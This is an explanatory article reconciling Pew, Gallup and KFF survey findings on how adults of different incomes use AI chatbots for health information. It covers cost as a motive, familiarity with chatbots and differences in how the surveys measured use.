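In Pew's survey, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Yet in both Gallup's and KFF's surveys, low-income users were more likely than others to say they turned to AI because they could not afford a doctor.

These findings are compatible because they are percentages of different groups. Pew's figures show how many people in each income group use chatbots for health, while the figures on cost show why users do so. Applying the shares of Gallup's lowest- and highest-income users who could not pay for a visit (32% and 2%) to Pew's figures gives a rough idea of how they fit together:

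| Out of every 100 adults | Lower income | Upper income |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for health | 28 | 48 |
| Use it partly because they cannot pay for a visit | 9 | 1 |
| Use it only for other reasons | 19 | 47 |

Gallup's income brackets differ from Pew's, and its definition of AI was broader, so the exact numbers can't be usefully compared. But the surveys show how cost can lead many people with low incomes to use AI while people with higher incomes still use it more. The difference in total use comes from people who use AI for other reasons, such as wanting a quick answer.

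People with higher incomes may be more used to chatbots. Pew Research Center notes that the demographic patterns in health use resemble those in chatbot use overall. In its February survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work tasks. An accountant who uses a chatbot every day to write emails can easily ask it about a blood test, while an office cleaner may have had no reason to learn how to use one.

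Liking free information is also different from being unable to pay for a doctor. In Pew's June survey, 22% of adults, or about two thirds of those who use chatbots for health information, used them to get it at little or no cost. In KFF's first poll of the year, only 19% of users said being unable to afford a provider was a major reason. A person with good insurance and a high income may still prefer a free answer to a $40 appointment.

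The income gap is less certain than it appears from Pew's figures. KFF's summary of its May poll says that AI use is more common among people with higher incomes or more education. But its detailed findings show little variation, with about three in ten people in each income and education group using AI for health at least monthly. Pew instead counted anyone who ever uses chatbots for one of its eight reasons. Perhaps better-off people are more likely to use AI for health occasionally, while regular use is more evenly spread. KFF could check this by publishing its "occasionally" answers by income.
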